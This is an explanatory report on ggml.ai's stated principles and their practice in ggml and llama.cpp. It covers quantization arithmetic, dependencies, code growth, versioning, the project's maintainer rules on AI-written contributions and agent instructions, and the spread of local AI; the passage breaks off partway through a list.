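# ggml.ai's principles: minimal code, an open core and community-driven development

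## The three principles and the company that stated them

ggml is a tensor library, meaning a body of code for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Neural networks consist mostly of such arithmetic. Georgi Gerganov, a software developer with a master's degree in medical physics, began writing ggml in 2022. Two well-known programs run on it: whisper.cpp, which turns speech into text, and llama.cpp, which runs large language models on many kinds of hardware, ordinary laptops included. In 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the library. The company's website states three principles under the heading "The ggml way": keep the code minimal, keep an open core, and "Explore and have fun!" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, bought ggml.ai in February 2026.

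The company and the library share a name, which causes some confusion. The code is kept under a separate organisation, ggml-org, on GitHub, a site where many programmers publish and review software. A diagram by ggml-org shows ggml at the top, with arrows down to whisper.cpp and llama.cpp, and from llama.cpp to plugins for two text editors. Many other programs also use ggml. Hugging Face's *Introduction to ggml* (2024) names Ollama, Jan, LM Studio and GPT4All, which are all for running models at home.

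Writing for ggml takes more work than writing for PyTorch, the usual Python library for machine learning. Multiplying two matrices takes one line in PyTorch once the matrices exist. In ggml, according to Hugging Face, the programmer reserves a block of memory, creates the matrices and fills them, builds a graph (a list of the operations to perform, in order), runs the graph, reads the result and frees the memory. A backend, the part of ggml for one kind of hardware, does the computing. In return, the programmer gets a great deal of control and a very small program, under 1 MB once compiled, compared with hundreds of megabytes for PyTorch. ggml has reserved memory at the start since its first release. *ggml 101* (carsontang, 2023) describes a single pool in that release's code, set up at the beginning, that holds every tensor. The company's website advertises the same trait as "Zero memory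 allocations during runtime".

### Inference, local AI and quantization

Inference is running a trained model to get output. Most people who use a language model send their text to a provider, whose servers do the inference. With local AI, the user's own device does it, and the first obstacle is usually memory. A model consists of parameters, the numbers set during training, and the device needs quick access to them for every fragment of text it produces.

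At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model fill 14 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB laptop. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In q4_0, one of the oldest formats in ggml, the program takes 32 parameters at a time and derives one scale factor from the largest of them, as *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025) explains. It then divides each parameter by that scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7. If the largest parameter in magnitude is −0.8, the scale factor is 0.1. A parameter of 0.23 is then stored as 2, which the program later reads back as 0.2, with an error of 0.03.

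The saving is easy to work out. Thirty-two numbers of 4 bits take 16 bytes, and the scale factor takes 2 more, so a block occupies 18 bytes:

18 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 32 parameters = 4.5 bits per parameter

7 billion parameters × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = about 3.9 GB

Real runs come close to this. A mid-2024 copy of the llama.cpp README (the introductory page of its code repository) on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, includes the log of a model with 13.02 billion parameters running on a Mac. The model needed 7,024 MB, again about 4.5 bits per parameter, plus 400 MB of working memory for a short text. It produced about 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

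Later formats are more elaborate. The "K" family groups 256 parameters into a super-block and splits that into smaller groups with their own scales. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), this improves fidelity when bits are few. A recent format for a family of 1-bit models, q1_0, has one scale for every 128 parameters. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that nobody explicitly laid out the design decisions behind the K formats. People built and adopted them with the reasoning largely unwritten.

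### From a hobby to a company

Gerganov writes in *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov* that he started ggml because he wanted to solve some machine-learning problems at work and practise his C. Ecosyste.ms dates the ggml repository to 18 September 2022. In a March 2023 interview with The Changelog, a podcast about software, he said he was inspired by Fabrice Bellard, a French programmer who had written a similar tensor library called LibNC. Gerganov was at the time, in his words, a "non-AI-believer" who wondered why people wasted so much effort on neural networks. He used ggml to run GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and posted the result online, but hardly anyone was interested.

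A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, its speech recognition model. Gerganov looked at the code and estimated that he had already written about 90% of what he needed. Ecosyste.ms dates the whisper.cpp repository to 25 September, one week after ggml's. One of the podcast's hosts said that OpenAI's version had taken about 20 hours to transcribe an episode on his Mac, while whisper.cpp took four or five minutes. That comparison overstates whisper.cpp's advantage. The host acknowledged that he might have set up OpenAI's version badly, and Gerganov pointed out that whisper.cpp's default decoding method needed less computation. Even so, the difference helps explain why people noticed whisper.cpp.

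llama.cpp came out of a sum. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and Gerganov calculated that the largest, with 65 billion parameters, would need about 40 GB at 4 bits. "So this can run on a MacBook", he told The Changelog. Meta's own code depended on PyTorch and on NVIDIA hardware, as Simon Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls. On Friday 10 March Gerganov came home from work, having had "the worst day", as he put it, and wrote the port. Willison quotes the first README, which gave the goal as running the model with 4-bit quantization on a MacBook and admitted that the program "was hacked in an evening".

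Gerganov needed only an evening because most of the work already existed. In a summary that carsontang reproduces, he explained that he started from ggml's example for GPT-J, an older open-weight model with a very similar design, and from an experimental branch that could already handle 4-bit numbers. He dropped some tensors, added others, changed the order of a few operations and patched together a tokenizer, the part that cuts text into pieces. He never ran Meta's original program, so he could only check whether the output looked sensible, which it did.

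The interview took place within days of this, before any public mention of a company, and it is the best evidence for what Gerganov wanted at the time. He was "mostly doing it for fun". He did not want to spend too many hours on the two projects and hoped others would take over much of the work. He thought anyone building a serious product should probably use an established framework instead of ggml. He liked software to be "super-minimal and without any third-party dependencies", meaning outside code that a program needs to be built or run. Part of this was taste, but he also thought simplicity would help attract users: "Every extra step that you add, it will push people away." He wanted whisper.cpp users to be able to download the code, type one command and start.

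Gerganov founded ggml.ai later that year. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross provided the pre-seed funding, a start-up's earliest outside money. Gerganov seems to have stayed a little uneasy about being the one who got paid. In a May 2024 copy of his sponsorship page, he wrote that he would be "much happier" if people sponsored the other contributors, and that money sent to him would most likely go on new Apple hardware.

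### "The ggml way", line by line

The first principle, headed "Minimal", is a single sentence. It begins "We like simplicity" and sets the aim of a codebase "as small and as simple as possible". The wording is nearly the same as Gerganov's on the podcast, except that dependencies now appear in a separate list of technical features. The sentence contains no number or test, and "as possible" leaves room for anything the developers judge necessary. Small and simple can also conflict. A fast routine for one particular chip adds code, and so does a tidy layer that hides the differences between chips. It is also unclear whether "the codebase" means ggml alone or llama.cpp too. The two are hard to separate, since the mid-2024 README describes llama.cpp as the "main playground" for new ggml features. The next section covers how the maintainers have applied the principle in their coding rules.

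Under the second principle, "Open Core", the library and related projects are available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The company states that the "development process is open and everyone is welcome to join", but adds that in the future it "may choose to develop extensions that are licensed for commercial use".

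That last sentence makes it open core and not simply open source. Open-source software comes with a licence that allows anyone to use, study, modify and pass on the code, however its makers earn their living. Open core is a business model in which a company gives away the main program and sells additions to it under a different licence. GitLab, which makes tools for software teams, is a standard example, with a free Community Edition under an MIT-style licence and a proprietary Enterprise Edition with more features. Many developers dislike the arrangement and do not regard it as true open source. A common worry is that a company that sells the extras has a reason to keep useful features out of the free part.

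The wording on the site is slightly odd, because the MIT licence already permits commercial use. Presumably the company meant extensions that customers would pay for, but it hardly needed to reserve the right to make them. Some open-core companies ask contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work, but MIT code can go into a closed product without one. Others had been doing this for some time. The mid-2024 README lists user interfaces that depend on llama.cpp, and it marks LM Studio, Msty and several more as proprietary. The sentence on the site therefore gives ggml.ai no legal power that its competitors lack, and works more as a notice to contributors that the company might one day sell such extensions itself. Even if the company later changed its mind, people who hold a copy of the code under the MIT licence would keep their rights to it.

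The third principle, "Explore and have fun!", is about the spirit of the work, while the invitation to join the community is under "Open Core", next to the licence and the commercial reservation. Under the third heading, the company writes, "We built ggml in the spirit of play", and encourages contributors to "try crazy ideas, build wild demos, and push the edge of what's possible". The interview is again the obvious source. Gerganov had filled whisper.cpp with small examples, including voice commands and a version that ran in a web page, and he said he was interested in "random, cool hacks".

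Two of the three principles describe habits that Gerganov had before the company existed. Openness was also a habit, but the talk of commercial extensions was new. Nothing in the interview corresponds to it, and it seems to have come with the investors, or at least with the need to have an answer for them. The site does not rank the principles, so the maintainers have to settle conflicts between them case by case. For example, a wild demo adds code, and welcoming everyone brings in people whose idea of simple differs from Gerganov's.

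### The manifesto and the older site

The project also has a link labeled "manifesto", which leads to discussion 205 in the llama.cpp repository. The llama.cpp README already had the link in mid-2023, between the links to the roadmap and to ggml, and a 2026 copy still has it near the top. In Debian Linux's ggml package, the link comes first under the title of the library's own README. The ggml.ai site has no mention of a manifesto, so people who find the project through its code start from a different document than those who find it through the company.

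The goal stated in the READMEs also grew. In March 2023 it was to run one model on a MacBook. By mid-2024, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, it was to run models with little setup and top performance on many kinds of hardware, including cloud servers. That is broader than the company's slogan, "AI at the edge", where the edge means the user's device rather than a data centre. Neither includes a reason for running models on people's own machines, such as privacy or cost.

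ggml's Hugging Face page listed eleven features in November 2024, and the 2026 site lists five under the same slogan. "Low-level cross-platform implementation" has replaced "Written in C", which is reasonable because Debian's package now contains about three times as much C++ as C. "Broad hardware support" has replaced a specific claim about Apple's chips. The new list omits automatic differentiation and two optimisation algorithms, which are tools for training models, and the remaining features suit a library that people use almost entirely for inference. Both lists include the absence of third-party dependencies.

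The only older source for the principles is a software directory's paraphrase of the site, which is weak evidence. aitools.fyi's *ggml.ai* mentions an open-core model under the MIT licence and a "spirit of play", so at least those two ideas were on the site by late 2024, though perhaps in different words. It also gives one address for business inquiries and another for job applicants, and says the company was looking for full-time developers who shared its vision of on-device inference. The 2026 page has neither address. It does include the sentence about commercial extensions, though the licence would let anyone else write them first.

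## Keeping the code small: dependencies, growth and version 1.0

ggml.ai follows its first principle, minimal code, by writing in plain C and C++, using no third-party dependencies, and setting memory use before a run begins. Each practice saves the user some trouble, which is easiest to see in comparison with the program Meta released with LLaMA.

Meta's program needed an NVIDIA card, and people had to install Python, PyTorch and CUDA (NVIDIA's software for general computing on its cards) in versions that matched one another and the card's driver. llama.cpp is compiled machine code, so users don't have to install an interpreter or match versions. According to a July 2026 copy of the llama.cpp README, people can install it with package managers such as Homebrew and winget, and a single command then downloads a model and starts it. C also makes the library easy to reuse, because nearly every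 programming language can call C functions. The README lists wrappers for more than a dozen languages, including Python, Rust and Delphi.

A model produces a long series of intermediate results, and many programs request memory for each one as it comes up. ggml has the whole graph of operations before it computes anything, so it can work out when each result is last needed and reuse that space for a later one. Suppose one operation produces A, a second turns A into B, and a third turns B into C, with 10 MB for each result. Storing them separately takes 30 MB, but A isn't needed once B exists, so C can go where A was, and 20 MB is enough. llama.cpp does this calculation at the start for the largest graph it expects and reserves the space, so if the machine has too little memory, the user usually finds out at once instead of halfway through an answer. The drawback is that llama.cpp also reserves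 memory for the longest text the user wants to allow, even if the actual text is short.

### What "no dependencies" covers

The same README advertises a "Plain C/C++ implementation without any dependencies", and near the bottom it lists five libraries by other people. cpp-httplib is a web server, nlohmann/json reads and writes JSON data, stb-image decodes images, miniaudio decodes audio, and subprocess.h starts other programs. Each is a single file under the MIT licence or in the public domain, and llama.cpp's developers keep copies in their repository.

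llama.cpp does depend on outside code, but users never have to fetch it. This moves work from users to maintainers. If someone finds a security hole in cpp-httplib, the maintainers have to copy in the fixed version and publish a new build, and everyone who runs the server has to update. The five libraries are used for the server, the tools, and image and sound handling, so the claim is closer to literally true for ggml.

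The claim of having no dependencies is weaker on graphics chips, even for ggml. Building version 1.1.0 for AMD cards requires ROCm 6.3, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, according to *ggml v1.1.0リリース* (2026) from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks local AI software. On Windows machines with Snapdragon chips, the build process downloads a prebuilt library of routines for the graphics chip. The project also still uses Python for the scripts that convert other model formats to GGUF, its own file format. The claim would be accurate if it said only that, on an ordinary processor, a person with a C++ compiler and a standard build tool can build llama.cpp and run a GGUF model without installing any third-party library.

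### The contributing guide and the CPU-first rule

The maintainers set out their coding rules in *CONTRIBUTING.md*, llama.cpp's guide for contributors. The first rule is to avoid third-party dependencies, extra files and extra headers. Contributors should also use basic `for` loops and avoid templates and "fancy-looking modern STL constructs". A template is a pattern from which the compiler generates a version of a function for each type of data. The STL is C++'s standard collection of ready-made containers and algorithms. Both tend to make code shorter, so the maintainers are accepting longer code in exchange for code that a newcomer can follow line by line.

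The guide explains that maintainers are choosy because most of the work on a feature comes after the merge, and the maintainer who merged it has to take over if the contributor leaves. The rules have two large exemptions, though. Isolated code for a single backend may depart from them, and older code does not have to comply.

Under llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, contributors adding a new model or feature should support only the CPU in the first pull request, "unless you have a good reason not to", and add CUDA and other backends in later ones. The rule is fairly recent. It was absent from the file at builds 5882 (mid-2025) and 6641, but was there by build 7593.

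ggml lets contributors divide the work of supporting a new model. A model in llama.cpp is a graph of ggml operations, such as matrix multiplication. If a new model uses only existing operations, it can run immediately on any backend that has them. If it needs a new operation, the contributor writes a CPU version and adds test cases. People with graphics cards can often use the model straight away, because ggml can use the CPU for any operation the card's backend lacks, though moving the data back and forth is slow. Someone with an NVIDIA card can then write the CUDA version, and someone with a Mac can write the Metal version for Apple's chips. The `test-backend-ops` program runs the same operation on two backends and checks that the results agree.

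Each reviewer thus gets a small change to read, and a contributor can start with an ordinary computer. But the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the later versions. Those for popular graphics cards will probably come quickly, while a model may stay slow on a rare chip for a long time.

### How much the code has grown

Debian publishes a line count with each package. Four packages of llama.cpp, from mid-2025 to February 2026, give a short series:

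| Package | C++ lines | C lines | Sum | Net lines added per build |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| llama.cpp 5882 | 189,548 | 115,889 | 305,437 | – |
| llama.cpp 6641 | 218,020 | 117,624 | 335,644 | 40 |
| llama.cpp 7593 | 329,391 | 48,249 | 377,640 | 44 |
| llama.cpp 7965 | 348,634 | 49,792 | 398,426 | 56 |

That is 30% growth in about seven months. The build number goes up by one with each merged change, so the last column gives the average net addition per change. This average is rising, but the final interval is short and a few large additions could account for the rise. The contributing guide also grew, from 127 lines to 185.

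The counts exclude blank lines and comments but include tests, examples, tools, llama.cpp's copy of ggml and any outside code Debian left in the package. Between the second and third packages, the C count fell by more than half while the C++ count jumped, perhaps because the counting tool reclassified some files, so the totals are more reliable than the separate C and C++ figures.

The tool also counts 10,836 lines of Lisp in the February package. These are almost certainly OpenCL, a language for graphics chips that shares a file extension with Lisp. If so, the OpenCL code nearly doubled over the series, from 5,741 lines, while C and C++ together grew by less than a third. The tool has no category for CUDA, Metal or Vulkan routines, so the table probably omits a good deal of hardware-specific code.

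Hugging Face's 2024 introduction to ggml says the core fits in fewer than five files. Debian's count of about 400,000 lines also includes everything around that core, so the two figures measure different things. The full repository is still large for a project whose first principle is to keep the code minimal.

Hardware and models explain much of this. The July README lists 17 backends, some of them unfinished and some sharing code (AMD and Moore Threads cards use the CUDA routines). By November, llama.cpp supported more than 150 variants of model architecture, as the developers announced in a post that EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) summarises. If developers had to write every model separately for every backend, they would face some 2,550 combinations:

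150 models × 17 backends = 2,550

ggml avoids this. A new model needs one graph, whatever the number of backends, and a new backend needs routines for at most about 100 operations, whatever the number of models. Number formats then multiply the routines. In ggml 1.1.0, for instance, developers added a 16-bit format called BF16 to several operations on the CPU and CUDA, to others on Vulkan, and to matrix multiplication on Metal. They also wrote special routines for older ARM processors that lack a particular instruction. Much of this bulk follows from the aim of running well on almost anything.

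Some of llama.cpp's growth is not needed to run a model on a new chip. Version 1.1.0, from late November 2026, added a long list of speech and music models and a redesigned chat page, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026). The developers build that page with SvelteKit, an outside framework, though they cut the code a browser initially loads by 63%. A week later, the server's built-in shell tool could keep long jobs running in the background, and the chat page had a slideshow. These additions are useful or fun, which fits the third principle.

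The pace has also picked up since Debian's February package. The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) tested build 12648 on 24 November, 4,683 builds after Debian's. If those changes added about 45 lines each, the earlier average, the total would now be around 600,000 lines, though this projection could be well off. In the same test, on one graphics card, build 12648 read a 512-token prompt about twice as fast as build 12004, but the other five workloads showed no clear difference.

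llama.cpp's interfaces have stayed simpler than its internals. A user still types one command. Developers can compile each backend separately and load it while the program runs, so a Mac owner doesn't need the CUDA code. Applications use llama.cpp through a limited set of functions, and llama.cpp's *semver* commit lists 233 of them as a baseline for checking compatibility. That is a lot for a newcomer to learn, but very little compared with the code behind it. However, the company's principle was about the codebase, where the developers seem to have put hardware and model support ahead of size.

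### Version 1.0.0 and the promise to applications

Until August 2026, llama.cpp had only build numbers. A new build could correct a typo or remove a function that an application used, and users couldn't tell which from the number. ggml had the same problem earlier. It switched to semantic versioning because build numbers made it hard for other projects to track changes and releases, according to the llama.cpp commit *ggml : introduce semantic versioning*.

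Semantic versioning uses three numbers. Developers raise the first, the major version, for incompatible changes, the second for compatible additions and the third for bug fixes. llama.cpp adopted the scheme with version 0.1.0, according to 0dev's *llama.cpp Releases Version v0.1.0, Transitioning to Semantic Versioning*. Version 0.2.0 followed on 21 August. The main purpose was to give package managers such as Homebrew and Debian something more reliable to depend on, according to a ggml project discussion reported in Schock's *Llama.cpp soll auf feste Versionsnummern umstellen* (2026).

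Application developers had reason to want this. llamafile, for example, packs llama.cpp and a model into one executable file. Its developers had already rebuilt it from the ground up, partly to make it easier to keep pace with the projects it builds on, according to *llamafile Reloaded*. In *llamafile v0.10.5*, they say they stay on one tested state of llama.cpp because the original "keeps moving". This gives them a stable base, but they get new models later.

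On 13 November 2026 the team released version 1.0.0 of both libraries, which Bevenius, Gerganov and a third colleague announced in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026). From then on, any incompatible change to either library's interface would raise that library's major version. The rule covers compatibility with both source code and compiled code, and compatibility with compiled code is easier to break by accident. Suppose a library fills in a 16-byte record, and a developer adds a field that makes it 24 bytes. An application's source may need no change, but a copy compiled earlier has set aside only 16 bytes, so the new library writes over whatever comes next in memory and the program may crash.

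The headline of Daws (2026), *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules*, slightly overstates the promise. The team promised to make breaking changes visible but did not promise to stop making them, so it could publish version 2.0.0 next month and still keep its promise.

ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* begins its summary with the removal of deprecated public functions, which still worked but which developers had been told to stop using. The release also removed some old masking operations, which keep a model from looking ahead in a text. These removals kept the code minimal, but the new rule makes them harder to repeat. Before 1.0, the maintainers could replace a function, delete the old one and leave application developers to update their code. Now they must either keep the old function beside the new one, which adds code, or raise the major version, which forces applications to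 adapt.

The public roadmap has become less prominent over the same period. The README linked to it at the top in mid-2023, but by July 2026 had replaced that link with links to the maintainers' pull requests and a list of operations. Under the contributing guide, maintainers may still close a pull request if the change is already on the roadmap and assigned to someone else. The November announcement is more informative about current priorities. According to EconoTimes' summary, the team was putting more resources into automated testing, with hardware support from NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel. It also wanted to protect code quality, reach users through more channels and keep adding model architectures, but the summary does not list a smaller codebase as a goal.

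The first releases under the new rule followed within two weeks. In ggml 1.1.0, released on 25 November, the developers deprecated `ggml_gated_delta_net()`, which computes one kind of model layer, and added a replacement. In llama.cpp 1.1.0, released a day later, they deprecated `llama_batch`, the long-standing way for applications to pass in tokens for processing, and added `llama_batch_ext` to replace it. Both old versions remain for now, as the rule requires, which makes the code larger.

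llama.cpp 1.1.1, on 4 December, is a harder case. It moved to ggml 1.2.0 and repaired a conversion script that had been silently corrupting parts of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which shows why the team wants more testing. But the developers also renamed functions in the new `llama_batch_ext` family, and Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) lists this as a break in compatibility. Only the third number changed. The functions are in a separate header for extensions, `llama-ext.h`, and serve a specialised kind of model, so the maintainers may regard them as outside the promise. If they do, an application developer needs to know which header a function comes from before trusting the version number.

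## Open development and play: who may contribute, and the rules on AI-written code

ggml.ai promises that everyone is welcome to join the development, but its website doesn't cover who decides which changes go in. llama.cpp's maintainers have written those rules down in their contributing guide. The guide matters for ggml too, because some of the library's development takes place in the llama.cpp and whisper.cpp repositories, according to ggml's README.

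### Who decides

Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md* defines three levels of participant. Contributors have contributed before but have no special privileges. Collaborators have made significant contributions and may look after particular parts of the code. Maintainers merge pull requests once the owners of the affected code have approved them. Collaborators could once merge changes too, but by October 2025 a change to llama.cpp's README had reserved that right for maintainers.

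A file called CODEOWNERS lists who owns which parts of the code. Owners review changes to their part, fix its bugs and help other developers with it. A contributor who wants to add a large piece of code has to find a collaborator willing to maintain it long term, and has to provide automated tests and the hardware to run them. For an unusual chip, that could mean giving the project access to a machine that has one.

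Maintainers can close a pull request, or decline to review it, for any reason, with no vote or appeal. The guide lists duplicates and breaches of its rules as typical reasons. According to llama.cpp's README, collaborators are invited based on their contributions. Neither document has a procedure for becoming a maintainer.

Anyone can therefore take part, but the maintainers control the code, along with people they have invited to oversee particular parts of it. Someone whose change they reject can still publish a modified copy under the MIT licence, but has no say over the version ggml-org releases.

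### Play in practice

llama.cpp itself is the best example of an experiment that became a product. In the first README, as Willison quotes it, Gerganov wrote, "I have no idea if it works correctly." He then posted a summary of the "hacking" process in issue 33 of the repository because it "might be useful for porting other models", in the words that carsontang reproduces. Other people did port them, and the July 2026 README lists more than 60 models and model families.

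His earlier GPT-2 experiment also serves as an introduction to ggml. The repository includes a minimal program for running GPT-2, and the contributing guide recommends it to people new to the library.

Support for running models in a web page developed in a similar way. In 2023 a browser version of whisper.cpp was one of Gerganov's small examples. By July 2026 llama.cpp had a backend for WebGPU, an interface that lets a web page use the computer's graphics chip, and the README linked to a browser demo. The backend is newer work, so it probably reuses the idea of the earlier example more than its code.

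The READMEs don't clearly mark any experiment as abandoned. The closest case is training, which the company's website no longer advertises. ggml's README still lists the training features, and one of the library's examples trains a small image classifier.

Many of the wilder projects are outside the main repository, so they add nothing to the code that llama.cpp's maintainers have to look after. ggml-org's plugins for the Vim and VS Code text editors, which use a local model to fill in code at the cursor, have their own repositories. Other people have built a maze game in which AI-controlled characters try to trick the player, and a version of llama.cpp that runs as a smart contract (a program on a blockchain).

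The README still calls llama.cpp the "main playground" for new ggml features. That committed the maintainers to little when the program was a few weeks old. Now any experiment they merge goes into the next build, which other people's applications may use, so someone has to review it properly first.

### The policy on AI-written code

AI coding tools have made changes much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to read them. In December 2025, developers debated how to handle this in llama.cpp's pull request 18388. One complained about an untested AI-written fix for a beginner's issue, and another replied that nearly everyone will use AI tools.

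Both points are reasonable. Maintainers label small, well-described tasks as good first issues so that newcomers can learn the code. Those tasks are also the easiest to hand to an AI, and an untested fix takes the exercise away from newcomers and leaves the maintainer to do the testing. But if nearly everyone uses AI tools, a complete ban would mostly penalize people who admit using them.

By February 2026, the maintainers did not accept pull requests that were "fully or predominantly AI-generated". A human had to write most of the code, and could use AI only to correct it or to fill out repetitive code that the person had already thought through. Code that an AI had first generated still counted as AI-generated after a person edited it. Contributors who used any AI-written code had to disclose how they had used AI, review the whole change by hand and be ready to explain every line.

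The maintainers also wrote instructions for AI coding agents in AGENTS.md, a file that agents read when they work on a repository. In February, llama.cpp's version barred agents from writing code for contributors. If a user asked an agent to "implement X", the agent was to stop and ask questions to make sure the user understood the task. If the user insisted, it was to warn them that reviewers might delay or reject their future pull requests. The same file allowed AI-generated code after "extensive human editing", which is hard to reconcile with the contributing guide's rule on edited code.

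Over the next few months the maintainers tightened the rules on AI-written text and relaxed the ones on code. In January llama.cpp's guide barred AI only from replying to reviewers. By February the ban included pull request descriptions, and by 30 March it also covered bug reports, feature requests and discussion posts. A copy of the guide from May has the same ban.

The maintainers relaxed the rule on code later. A copy of llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* from 1 April still prohibited agents from writing code. Within the next two months, the maintainers began to allow it, provided the contributor had already designed the solution "and can implement it themselves". Pull request 24111, from June, deleted the second condition. The maintainers merged it, and a fork's copy of the file from 21 June has the new text.

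The June change was smaller than it might seem, since AI could already write code for a solution the contributor had designed. It should help someone who knows how a change ought to work but can't write good C++. The contributor must still understand the code fully, debug it independently and discuss it with reviewers without AI help. Most people who can do all this could probably have written the code themselves, though more slowly.

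The maintainers also left an older sentence at the top of the file that requires a human to write most of the code. Suppose a contributor designs a 200-line change, writes 20 lines and has an AI write the other 180. The maintainers should reject the change under that sentence, but they can accept it under the list of permitted uses further down if the contributor understands it. The file doesn't specify which rule takes priority, so the reviewer has to decide.

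Under the June text, fully autonomous agents must also stay away and remove llama.cpp from their list of targets. Agents that work for a person must not use em dashes or open pull requests on that person's behalf, and automated submissions can lead to a ban. One reviewer of pull request 24111 complained that people adding new models copied existing code and scattered useless comments through it. The author asked for a real case, the reviewer pointed to pull request 22540, and the author added examples of good and bad comments. The file grew by 80 lines, many of them devoted to such examples.

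The new file states the maintainers' main argument: "Fully AI-generated PRs provide no value; maintainers have AI tools too." Gerganov, for example, said in a June comment that Willison (2026) reposted that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B, a model that runs on his own machines, almost daily for "small mundane tasks" at ggml-org. He thought he would use it much more if he didn't have to spend so much time reviewing pull requests. If that is typical of the maintainers, another AI-written pull request adds to the reviewing they already lack time for.

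### How other projects handle it

llama.cpp's policy is fairly ordinary by the standards of large open-source projects. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied AI rules at 67 projects, as they stood in February 2026. They put 14 in a prohibitionist group and 13 in a group that applies its normal quality rules whether or not a contributor used AI. The other 40 accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, and Yang and colleagues use llama.cpp as an example. That seems right for the June rule but generous for February's, when the maintainers were telling agents not to write code at all.

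*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies from popular projects and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a high level of human involvement, and nearly half require disclosure. The three most common measures against low-quality AI work were closing pull requests aggressively, banning users and barring fully autonomous agents. llama.cpp's rules include all three.

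*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) measures the problem that these policies address. The study searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality, low-value AI output. The search looked for words such as "slop" and "ai spam" in titles and labels, up to the end of July 2026. Removing 173 false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then stayed about level.

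Most of these changes were small, with a median of 37 lines added or deleted. Two thirds were linked to an existing issue, so the complaint about the beginner's issue may describe a common pattern. Only 14% of the authors disclosed AI use at the start. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, and half of the rest were closed within about six hours.

The 0.6% merge rate is less informative than it looks, because maintainers mark pull requests as slop when they don't want them, and so rarely merge them. The sample excludes AI-written changes that maintainers liked, so the study can't show how much good work a stricter rule would keep out. The sample is also skewed towards two repositories, which account for 42% of the cases. The larger, with 454 cases, is Transformers, a library run by Hugging Face.

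Raskin and colleagues don't mention llama.cpp. When their paper came out, they had not yet uploaded the replication package containing the full list of 76 repositories, so it is unclear whether llama.cpp is one of them. Its absence would mean little, because the data omits maintainers who close AI-written changes without using one of the search terms. The evidence that llama.cpp has this problem comes from its own maintainers. Until June, their AGENTS.md file said that many of the pull requests they received each week were AI-generated work that the submitters couldn't explain, and that reviewing one often took more effort than writing the change directly.

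### Is everyone still welcome?

The policy protects reviewers, but it also narrows the promise that everyone is welcome. How well this tradeoff works varies by rule. Explaining their code takes serious contributors very little effort and saves reviewers a lot of time. The same is true of the ban on automated submissions. Without rules like these, maintainers would have less time for newcomers who want to learn, and those newcomers would benefit less from the invitation to contribute.

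The ban on AI-written posts does more harm. It makes no exception for translation, so a user with weak English has to struggle to write a bug report that an AI could have made clear. The maintainers say AI-written posts tend to be long and waste reviewers' time, but a length limit would solve some of that.

The rule that a human must write most of a change is the hardest to defend. A reviewer's workload depends on the size of the change, the quality of the tests and whether the author can answer questions. Who typed most of the lines doesn't directly determine any of these, and reviewers can't measure how much a human wrote. The best argument for the rule is that people who write most of a change themselves probably understand it better on average. But the maintainers already have a separate requirement that contributors understand their changes, and they can close any contribution they like.

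The claim that fully AI-generated changes have no value is also slightly overstated. The maintainers have AI tools, but they are unlikely to have every chip that llama.cpp supports. Someone who has an AI write a fix for a rare graphics card and tests it thoroughly on that card has done something the maintainers might not be able to do. Under the June text, the maintainers would still reject the fix if that person couldn't explain the code.

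The restrictions on AI-written code matter less for play, because the maintainers exempt private forks. Anyone can have an AI write a crazy demo on top of llama.cpp, and the rules apply only if that person wants the maintainers to review and accept the code.

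## The open core, the sale to Hugging Face and the spread of local AI

The contribution rules matter only to people who want the maintainers to accept their code. Many others have helped spread llama.cpp without contributing code, by building it into applications or publishing models in its format. The MIT licence allows this, but ggml.ai's website doesn't explain how the licence would lead to widespread local AI.

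### A reconstructed theory of change

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an organisation's work should bring about its goal. The one below is a reconstruction that fits what Gerganov and Hugging Face have written and done, but neither has set it out in this form.

1. Code that runs on ordinary machines attracts users. Within a day of llama.cpp's release in March 2023, Willison, in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, reported running the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on his laptop. He had wanted a model of GPT-3's class on his own hardware "for ages", and the quantized model took up only 4 GB.
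2. Some of those users add support for other hardware. The first README was about a MacBook, and the one from July 2026 lists 17 backends.
3. The MIT licence lets developers build applications on the code, and these reach people who would never compile a program. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, names Ollama, LM Studio and Jan as tools that run on llama.cpp's engine.
4. GGUF becomes the common format, because anyone who publishes a GGUF file reaches the users of all these applications at once. Hugging Face's transformers library, which most model makers use to define their models, has been able to open GGUF files since May 2024, according to a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026).
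5. Model makers then support the format, which gives users more models and attracts more users. After OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, llama.cpp gained support for the model's native 4-bit format through a collaboration with Nvidia, which llama.cpp's README lists among its news.

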